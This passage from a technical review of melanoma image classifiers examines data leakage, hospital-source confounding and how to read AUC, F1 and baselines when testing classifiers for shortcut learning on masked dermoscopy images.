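The lesion identifiers are sometimes wrong or missing. Abhishek and colleagues used software to find the 1,000 most similar pairs of images in HAM10000, then checked by eye the pairs with different lesion identifiers. Eighteen of these pairs showed the same lesion. Other images have no identifier, including 2,084 in the ISIC 2019 training set. *CNN Sample-Size Effects Across Biomedical Datasets* reports splitting ISIC 2017 by image because patients were hard to identify, and warns that this may have inflated accuracy.

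Removing duplicate images doesn't make a random split safe. According to ISIC Archive's *ISIC Balanced*, the balanced set that Cassidy and colleagues built after removing duplicates has 9,810 images but only 6,558 identified lesions and 1,513 identified patients. Some of the images may lack identifiers, but a random split would probably still put different photographs of many lesions in both the training and test sets.

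Even when images are grouped by lesion, different moles from the same patient can end up in both the training and test sets. This matters most for ISIC 2020, which has one image per lesion, apart from 425 accidental copies, but an average of 16 lesions per patient. Repeated patients can raise or lower a test score, whereas repeated photographs of one lesion nearly always raise it. A score can fall because many patients with melanoma have only one. The set's 584 melanomas come from 428 patients, so this is true of at least 272 of them. If that melanoma is in the test set, all of the patient's training images are benign, and a network that recalled their label would get the melanoma wrong.

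### When the hospital predicts the diagnosis

Even with a perfect grouped split, a network may be able to tell where a photograph came from. Suppose that a dataset combines 1,000 images from each of two hospitals, with 5% melanomas at hospital A and 40% at hospital B:

| | Melanomas | Other lesions |
|---|---|---|
| Hospital A | 50 | 950 |
| Hospital B | 400 | 600 |

A network that recognises the hospital and nothing else gives every image from B the same high score and every image from A the same low one. Of the 450 × 1,550 = 697,500 pairs of a melanoma and another lesion, it orders 400 × 950 = 380,000 correctly and 50 × 600 = 30,000 wrongly. The other 287,500 pairs come from the same hospital and are ties. Its AUC is

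(380,000 + 287,500 / 2) / 697,500 ≈ 0.75

This is higher than the large-box score, although the network can't distinguish melanomas from moles at either hospital. Even if it identifies the hospital correctly for only 90% of the images of each diagnosis, the AUC is still 0.70.

Published counts give similar figures for real datasets:

| Combined sources | Melanoma rates | AUC from the source alone |
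|---|---|---|
| ISIC 2019 and ISIC 2020 | 18% and 1.8% | 0.75 |
| Two Vienna collections within HAM10000 | 20% and 0.6% | 0.78 |
| Barcelona and HAM10000 training images | 23% and 11% | 0.60 |

In *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, Bissoto (2024) draws the problem as a causal diagram. The way a hospital takes pictures produces the artefacts, and the hospital's participation in the dataset connects them to the diagnosis. The artefacts can then predict melanoma even if the hospital photographs all its patients in the same way.

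The evidence that networks can identify the source of a dermoscopic image is mostly indirect. Bolelli and colleagues state that networks can recognise camera models and their settings, but the paper they cite is about chest X-rays. Images from different sources do differ in ways a network could plausibly detect. HAM10000 images measure 600 × 450 pixels, while Barcelona's are square and some have a dark frame. Squeezing both into squares would stretch only the HAM10000 lesions, so even the shape of the cover over the lesion could help reveal the source.

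A researcher could easily test directly whether the image source is recognisable without the lesion, by covering the lesions in nevus images from several hospitals and training a network to identify the hospital. Using only nevi would stop the network from exploiting differences in melanoma rates between hospitals. A high score would show that the source is recognisable, but not that a melanoma classifier uses it.

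### Controls for image source

The easiest control is to calculate the AUC separately for each source. In the two-hospital example, the AUC is 0.75 for the pooled images but 0.5 within each hospital. But splitting the images this way can leave very few melanomas per source. With 50 melanomas and 950 other lesions, an AUC near 0.5 has a standard error of about 0.04, so a weak background cue could easily go unnoticed.

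A hospital can also contain several image sources, as the two Vienna collections show, so the groups should be as narrow as the records allow. The ISIC 2020 dataset doesn't record which cameras were used. Rotemberg and colleagues chose among repeat photographs of benign lesions to make imaging dates similar for patients with and without a melanoma, partly to reduce differences in lighting and camera type.

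The researcher can also match the hospitals' melanoma rates before training. In the example, keeping 50 melanomas and 200 other lesions from hospital A, and 150 and 600 from hospital B, gives both a rate of 20%. Predicting melanoma from the hospital alone then gives an AUC of exactly 0.5, but the matching discards half the images. The rates should match in both the training and the test set. If only the test rates match, a network may still have learned to rely on the hospital, and its score may underestimate what it could have learned from the rest of the background.

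Matching doesn't remove cues within a hospital. If staff at hospital B put rulers next to suspicious lesions, the rulers will still predict melanoma there. Testing on images from a hospital with no images in the training set can help show whether such a cue works elsewhere.

### The external test in Modena

Bolelli and colleagues ran the largest such test covered here. They trained two networks on the combined ISIC 2019 and 2020 images, then tested them on held-out ISIC images and on 25,849 images taken at the University Hospital of Modena between 2003 and 2019. These are the melanoma AUCs for unmodified images:

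| Network | ISIC | Modena |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B3 | 0.967 | 0.798 |
| ResNet-152 | 0.957 | 0.787 |

Shortcuts could explain part of this 17-point fall. Only 7% of the Modena images have a ruler, 1.9% have ink and none have colour patches, so a network that relied on these artefacts would have lost most of those cues. Telling ISIC 2019 images from ISIC 2020 ones would not help on the Modena images either.

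But losing that last cue, dataset identity, would probably explain only about 1 point of the 17-point fall. By the bell-curve calculation used earlier, an independent cue with an AUC of 0.75 would raise a score of 0.956 to only 0.967. The loss could explain more if having such an easy cue also kept the network from learning enough about the lesions.

Bolelli and colleagues list other possible causes, namely differences in lighting, resolution, image quality, centring and cameras. The ISIC test may also have been easier, because doctors did not biopsy 94% of the lesions in the 2020 set, and many of those were probably obvious moles. The researchers removed duplicate images but don't describe grouping images by lesion or patient, so repeated lesions may also have raised the ISIC score.

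Repeated images can't fully explain such falls in general. Pınar and colleagues grouped the HAM10000 images by lesion, trained six networks and tested them on 15,172 images from Barcelona. Balanced accuracy still fell by 25 points, although the AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84. The Barcelona images were also harder, because Hernández-Pérez and colleagues had deliberately included lesions on nails and mucous membranes, and some too large for the dermatoscope.

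Bissoto's results also suggest that artefacts only partly explain poor scores on external datasets. Training networks to be less sensitive to artefacts did not generally improve their scores on four other sets of skin images, but it should have if artefacts were the main cause.

A good external score doesn't prove that a network uses the right features, either. A network that measured only how much of the image the lesion fills would do almost as well in Modena as on the ISIC images, although that cue may come from how the image was framed. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a paper on dental X-rays, cites Youssef and colleagues' argument that hospitals should repeat validation locally wherever they use a model, because passing one external test doesn't establish that it works in general.

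The Modena images would be a good set for repeating the covering test, because so few of them show rulers, ink or colour patches that these could hardly explain a high score. The baseline would be 0.65 rather than 0.5, because the area of the large-box cover alone scores 0.65 on those images.

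## Reading precision, recall and F1

If a network's F1 drops when researchers cover the lesion, the drop suggests that the lesion helped to predict the diagnosis. That is more a sign against reliance on shortcuts than for it. Only the part of the remaining score that exceeds a suitable baseline is evidence that the network used other cues.

### Which way the evidence points

Covering the lesion at test time reduces a network that uses only the lesion to chance performance, but does not affect one that uses only rulers. So a large drop in performance, if it means anything, is evidence against reliance on shortcuts.

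A fall is evidence of a shortcut when researchers change the suspected shortcut and leave the lesion alone:

| What the researchers change | If the score falls | If the score holds up |
|---|---|---|
| They cover the lesion | The lesion was informative, or the cover disturbed the network | Something else in the image predicts the label |
| They remove or reverse a suspected shortcut | The network relied on it, or the edit disturbed the network | The network doesn't need it for these images |

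The colour-patch experiment belongs in the second row. Pasting a patch into malignant images cut recall from 88.6% to 19.1% while the lesion was still visible.

*From What to How* (2025) tests a simple classifier trained on the output of WhyLesion-CLIP, a network that matches skin images with text, to separate melanomas from other lesions in ISIC 2019. The researchers suspected that the classifier treated a reddish background as a sign that the lesion was not melanoma, so they altered the red colouring of the test images. Recall fell from 80.5% to 59.9%, and specificity rose from 68.1% to 82.8%. The classifier therefore responds to red, but whether that is a shortcut depends on where the red was, since redness inside a lesion can be medically meaningful.

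This effect would not have shown up in F1. If 17.9% of the test images were melanomas, as in the ISIC 2019 training set, F1 was about 0.49 before the edit and 0.50 after it, because the drop in false alarms offset the extra missed melanomas.

No dermoscopy study seems to argue outright that a lower F1 on covered images proves shortcut reliance. In *Interpretable AI for Dermoscopy Images of Pigmented Skin Lesions* (2024), Defresne, Coutier and colleagues used a private dataset of 104,000 images with ten diagnoses, and trained a new EfficientNet-B4 on the images with a box over 70% of the pixels. Accuracy fell from 73% to 35% and AUC from 0.92 to 0.68. They were right to base their inference on the scores being better than random rather than on the fall. But the test doesn't show that the dataset contains "spurious correlations", as they concluded, because the model could have used the position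 of the box or a real sign in the skin.

Attia and Mukherjee go further and list the 2019 result as the extreme case of classifiers exploiting shortcuts, with a signal that "lay entirely outside the lesion". That network was trained with the lesions covered, so its signal had to come from outside the lesion, except for whatever the cover revealed. The description doesn't apply to networks trained on ordinary photographs.

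Scores can also fall whichever part of the image is missing. *A Study of Artifacts on Melanoma Classification Under Diffusion-Based Perturbations* reports that, on ISIC 2018, HAM10000 and PH2, training on whole images works better than training on only the lesion or only the background. A fall alone therefore doesn't show that a classifier relies on shortcuts, since removing the lesion itself also lowers performance.

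### Scores that need no photograph

A covered-image score only means something next to the score that a network could get without looking at the picture. If a share p of the test images are melanomas, calling every image melanoma gives a precision of p and a recall of 1, so

F1 = 2p / (1 + p)

Never answering "melanoma" gives an accuracy of 1 − p and an F1 of 0. Flagging a random share q of the images gives an F1 of 2pq / (p + q), which is highest when q is 1. All of these strategies have an AUC of 0.5, but their other scores vary a lot between datasets:

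| Test images | Melanoma rate | Accuracy from never flagging | F1 from always flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| HAM10000 | 11.1% | 88.9% | 0.20 |
| ISIC 2019 | 17.9% | 82.1% | 0.30 |
| ISIC 2020 | 1.8% | 98.2% | 0.03 |
| Atlas, three-class subset | 28.9% | 71.1% | 0.45 |

An F1 of 0.30 on covered images would therefore be no better than always answering "melanoma" on ISIC 2019, but well above that baseline on HAM10000. A network can also score above a constant answer on one metric and below it on another. On HAM10000, Donde's YOLO network had an accuracy of 85.1%, which is lower than never answering "melanoma" would give, and an F1 of 0.348, which is higher than always answering "melanoma" would give.

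With several diagnoses, the result also depends on how researchers average F1 over the classes. Macro F1 is the plain average, while weighted F1 counts each class in proportion to its size. Suppose that a network calls every HAM10000 image a nevus:

- Its accuracy is 6,705 / 10,015 ≈ 0.67.
- Its F1 for nevi is 2 × 0.67 / 1.67 ≈ 0.80, and its F1 for the other six classes is 0.
- Its weighted F1 is 0.67 × 0.80 ≈ 0.54.
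- Its macro F1 is 0.80 / 7 ≈ 0.11.

A program that doesn't use the images would also get a weighted F1 of 0.54, so that score with every lesion covered is not strong evidence of shortcuts.

Random guessing is often too low a baseline. If a program guesses each diagnosis as often as it occurs, its expected accuracy is the sum of the squared class shares. That is 48% on HAM10000, compared with 67% for always answering "nevus". Defresne and colleagues report a random accuracy of 17.8%, based on class frequencies in the training set. If they mean guesses in those proportions, the most common of their ten diagnoses could make up as much as 36% of the images. Always choosing that diagnosis could then match the covered network's accuracy of 35%. Their AUC of 0.68 is better evidence that the covered images help predict the diagnosis.

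### When 50% is the wrong baseline

*Unmasking Biases and Reliability Concerns in Convolutional Neural Networks Analysis* (Okonoda, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the choice of baseline matters. The team cut five squares of 20 × 20 pixels, one from each corner and one from the centre, from each image in 13 cancer datasets, including several from dermoscopy. They then trained four standard networks on each set of squares. Nearly every accuracy was above 50%, the level they called "mere chance", and they concluded that the networks were using information unrelated to the disease.

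A coin toss would score 50%, but a constant answer can score much higher. The official ISIC 2017 test set has 117 melanomas in 600 images, so never answering "melanoma" scores exactly 80.5%. On ISIC 2017, VGG16 scored about 80.5% with every set of squares, slightly more than with whole images.

On DermaMNIST, the shrunken version of HAM10000, all four networks scored 93.42% on all four corners. Sixteen identical scores strongly suggest that the networks gave every image the same answer. But 93.42% doesn't fit the labels Okonoda and colleagues describe. They counted melanomas and basal cell carcinomas as cancer, and these make up 16% of HAM10000, so never answering "cancer" should score about 84%. Always giving the negative answer would score 93.45% if the positive class were basal cell carcinomas and vascular lesions, so the researchers may have mixed up the class numbers.

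They also ran tests with equal numbers of images per class and reported precision, recall and F1 for these. They describe the networks' accuracy on the ISIC 2018 squares, about 63%, as better than chance. Recall was between 1.6% and 8.2%, so the networks missed more than nine in ten cancers. These numbers can't come from a balanced test set, where a recall of 8% would limit accuracy to 54%, so probably only the training images were balanced. The scores for whole images imply that about 38% of the test images showed cancer, so a classifier that never answered "cancer" would have been about 62% accurate.

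The opposite constant answer appears in their results for slides of bowel tissue. With the column headings in the correct order, Inception V3 had a precision and accuracy of 81.4%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 89.7% on three of the four corners. A model that called every image cancer would get the same scores if 81.4% of the images were cancer, since its F1 would be 2 × 0.814 / 1.814 ≈ 0.897. The F1 of almost 90% is therefore no evidence that the network learned anything from the squares.

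The corners may still contain useful cues. A network can rank images better than chance yet assign them all the same class if every score falls on one side of the threshold. AUC would reveal that ranking, but accuracy and F1 can't.

### How the threshold changes the fall

Bolelli and colleagues trained an EfficientNet-B3 on black-and-white lesion silhouettes alone, and it had an AUC of 0.80. About 8.8% of the test images were melanomas, so labelling every image as melanoma would give an F1 of 0.16.

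At a threshold of 0.5, the network's recall was only 0.066 and its F1 was 0.12, worse than the constant answer. Bolelli and colleagues then used the validation images to pick the threshold whose point on the ROC curve came closest to perfect recall with no false alarms. This was about 0.06. In approximate numbers of test images:

| Threshold | Melanomas flagged, of about 915 | Other lesions flagged | Precision | Recall | F1 |
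|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 60 | 27 | 0.69 | 0.066 | 0.12 |
| About 0.06 | 780 | 4,430 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.26 |

Both rows describe the same network and the same ranking of images. Bolelli and colleagues use the example to warn that a high AUC can mislead, since a tool that misses 93% of melanomas is useless in a clinic. Their warning is fair for a clinical tool, but the F1 of 0.12 is the misleading number when the question is whether silhouettes predict melanoma.

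The low recall at 0.5 is what we should expect from a weak cue. An irregular outline might raise the probability of melanoma from 9% to 30%, which is useful information but never crosses 50%. A short calculation shows why 0.5 is a poor threshold for F1 in general. If F is the number of flagged images and P the number of melanomas, then

F1 = 2TP / (F + P)

F1 is 2TP/(2TP + FP + FN), so flagging one more image with melanoma probability s adds 2s to the numerator, on average, and 1 to the denominator. This raises F1 only if 2s is greater than the current F1. If the probabilities are accurate, the best threshold is therefore half the highest F1 the network can reach, which is 0.45 for a network that can reach 0.9 and 0.15 for one that can reach only 0.3. Using 0.5 for both lowers the weaker network's F1 much more, and in a covering test the weaker network is usually the one given the images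 with the lesion covered.

The apparent cost of removing everything but the silhouette therefore depends heavily on the threshold. The same team tested both networks on the Modena images too, where 16.7% are melanomas:

| Test images and threshold | F1, unmodified images | F1, silhouettes alone | F1 from always flagging |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISIC, 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.12 | 0.16 |
| ISIC, set on validation images | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.16 |
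| Modena, 0.5 | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.29 |
| Modena, set on validation images | 0.40 | 0.37 | 0.29 |

When all colour, texture and skin were removed from the Modena images, the F1 score collapsed in one row and barely changed in the other. The AUC fell from 0.80 to 0.70, a moderate loss that neither pair of F1 scores shows.

Bolelli and colleagues chose the validation threshold to balance recall against false alarms, not to maximise F1, so it lowered F1 for unmodified ISIC images from 0.75 to 0.47. Recall rose from 0.72 to 0.95, but precision fell from 0.78 to 0.32. For silhouettes, the threshold gave a higher recall and false-alarm rate on the test images (85% and 47%) than on the validation images (75% and 35%). The validation set had only 1,159 images, about 102 of them melanomas.

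Equal F1 scores at one threshold can also hide a difference in AUC. When Bolelli and colleagues predicted melanoma from only the area of the cover, F1 was 0.25 for silhouette, box and large-box covers, but the AUCs were 0.72, 0.72 and 0.62 respectively.

### Why the ratio isn't a share

Another tempting calculation is to divide the covered score by the full score and call the result the share of performance that comes from shortcuts. The silhouette network shows how arbitrary that number is:

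| Measure on the ISIC test images | Silhouettes alone | Unmodified images | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 at a threshold of 0.5 | 0.12 | 0.75 | 16% |
| F1 at the validation threshold | 0.26 | 0.47 | 54% |
| AUC | 0.80 | 0.97 | 83% |
| AUC above 0.5 | 0.30 | 0.47 | 65% |

Subtracting the chance level, as in the last row, removes one error, but the result is still not the share of performance that comes from outside the lesion. In the 2019 experiment by Bissoto and colleagues, the large-box network kept 58% of the margin over chance within ISIC, with an AUC of 71.1% against 86.3%. When Bissoto, Valle and Avila kept the lesion and averaged the background, the network reached 81.5%, or 87% of the same margin. These percentages add up to 145%, whereas the shares from outside and inside the lesion would add up to 100%.

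They exceed 100% partly because AUC points aren't additive and partly because the two kinds of image can share information, such as the lesion's size. These scores also don't show how much a network trained on whole photographs relies on each part.

An experiment on brain scans shows that the background can contain plenty of information about the label even when removing it barely affects a network's accuracy. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (2026) describes linear classifiers trained on the features of pretrained networks to recognise four classes of scan. These classifiers reached 84% to 89% accuracy with only the background visible, compared with 91% to 94% on full images, so the background alone preserved about nine tenths of the margin over chance (25%). Yet removing the background from the test images of fully fine-tuned networks lowered their accuracy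 by only 0.4 to 1.3 points.

### What to report

AUC is the best single score for testing whether covered images predict the label, because it needs no threshold. Sourget and colleagues chose it for their X-ray and eye experiments for this reason. When melanomas are rare, a precision-recall curve adds information that AUC does not show. It plots precision against recall as the threshold moves, and random guessing gives a flat line at the melanoma rate rather than at 0.5. For the silhouette network, the curve would show a precision of 15% at a recall of 85%.

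If a study also reports precision, recall and F1, the researchers should set a separate threshold for each kind of image, using validation images with the same masking and the same rule each time. One good rule is to fix recall at, say, 80% and compare precision. The paper can also report scores at a threshold of 0.5 if it labels them clearly.

The melanoma rate in the test set matters as much as the threshold. *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals* (2026) describes a dataset with all 584 melanomas from ISIC 2020 and ten randomly chosen benign images for each, which raises the melanoma rate from 1.8% in the full set to about 9%. A network with the same 80% recall and 90% specificity on both sets would have an F1 of 0.57 at the higher rate and 0.22 at the lower one. Sampling like this is reasonable, but the resulting F1 can't be compared with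 one from the full set.

Printing the confusion matrix is the simplest way to let readers check all this. *Design of a feature-optimized hybrid CNN–Transformer model for melanoma-vs.-non-melanoma classification* gives one for its ISIC 2019 test images, with 650 true positives, 29 false negatives, 26 false positives and 3,096 true negatives. From these counts, a reader can work out that 17.9% of the images were melanomas and that the network's F1 was 0.96, compared with 0.30 for labelling every image as melanoma.

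To estimate how the score would change with other patients, researchers can resample the test set many times and recalculate the score, drawing patients rather than individual images so that each patient's images stay together. Repeated training runs on the same test images don't measure this variation. The number of melanomas usually limits how narrow the interval around the score can be. The ISIC 2020 sample above has 969 test images but only 85 melanomas, so a recall of 70% has a 95% interval of roughly 60% to 80%.

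Small shifts in precision and recall are easy to overinterpret. When training on lesion-only images first lowered recall by 3 points and raised precision by 2, the network also flagged about 7% fewer images than the ordinary one. Donde blamed the missed melanomas on poorer attention to the lesion, but raising the ordinary network's threshold a little would also usually lower recall and raise precision. The validation set probably had about 1,300 melanomas. If so, the drop in recall is only about 1.6 standard errors, treating the two results as independent.

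When two networks are tested on the same images, a paired comparison can detect smaller differences in recall than one that treats the results as independent samples. Suppose one network catches 60 of 85 melanomas and the other catches 51. Treated as independent samples, their recalls of 71% and 60% differ with a p-value of about 0.15. Now suppose the first network caught 12 melanomas that the second missed, and the second caught 3 that the first missed. If the networks were equally good, each of these 15 disagreements would be equally likely to favor either network, and a split at least as uneven as 12 to 3 would occur 3.5% of the time.

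The DeLong test serves the same purpose for AUCs from the same images. Sourget and colleagues trained five networks for each kind of image and called a difference significant if the test gave p < 0.05 for at least three of the five. In a covering test, researchers can use the DeLong test to compare the network with a baseline that is given only the cover.
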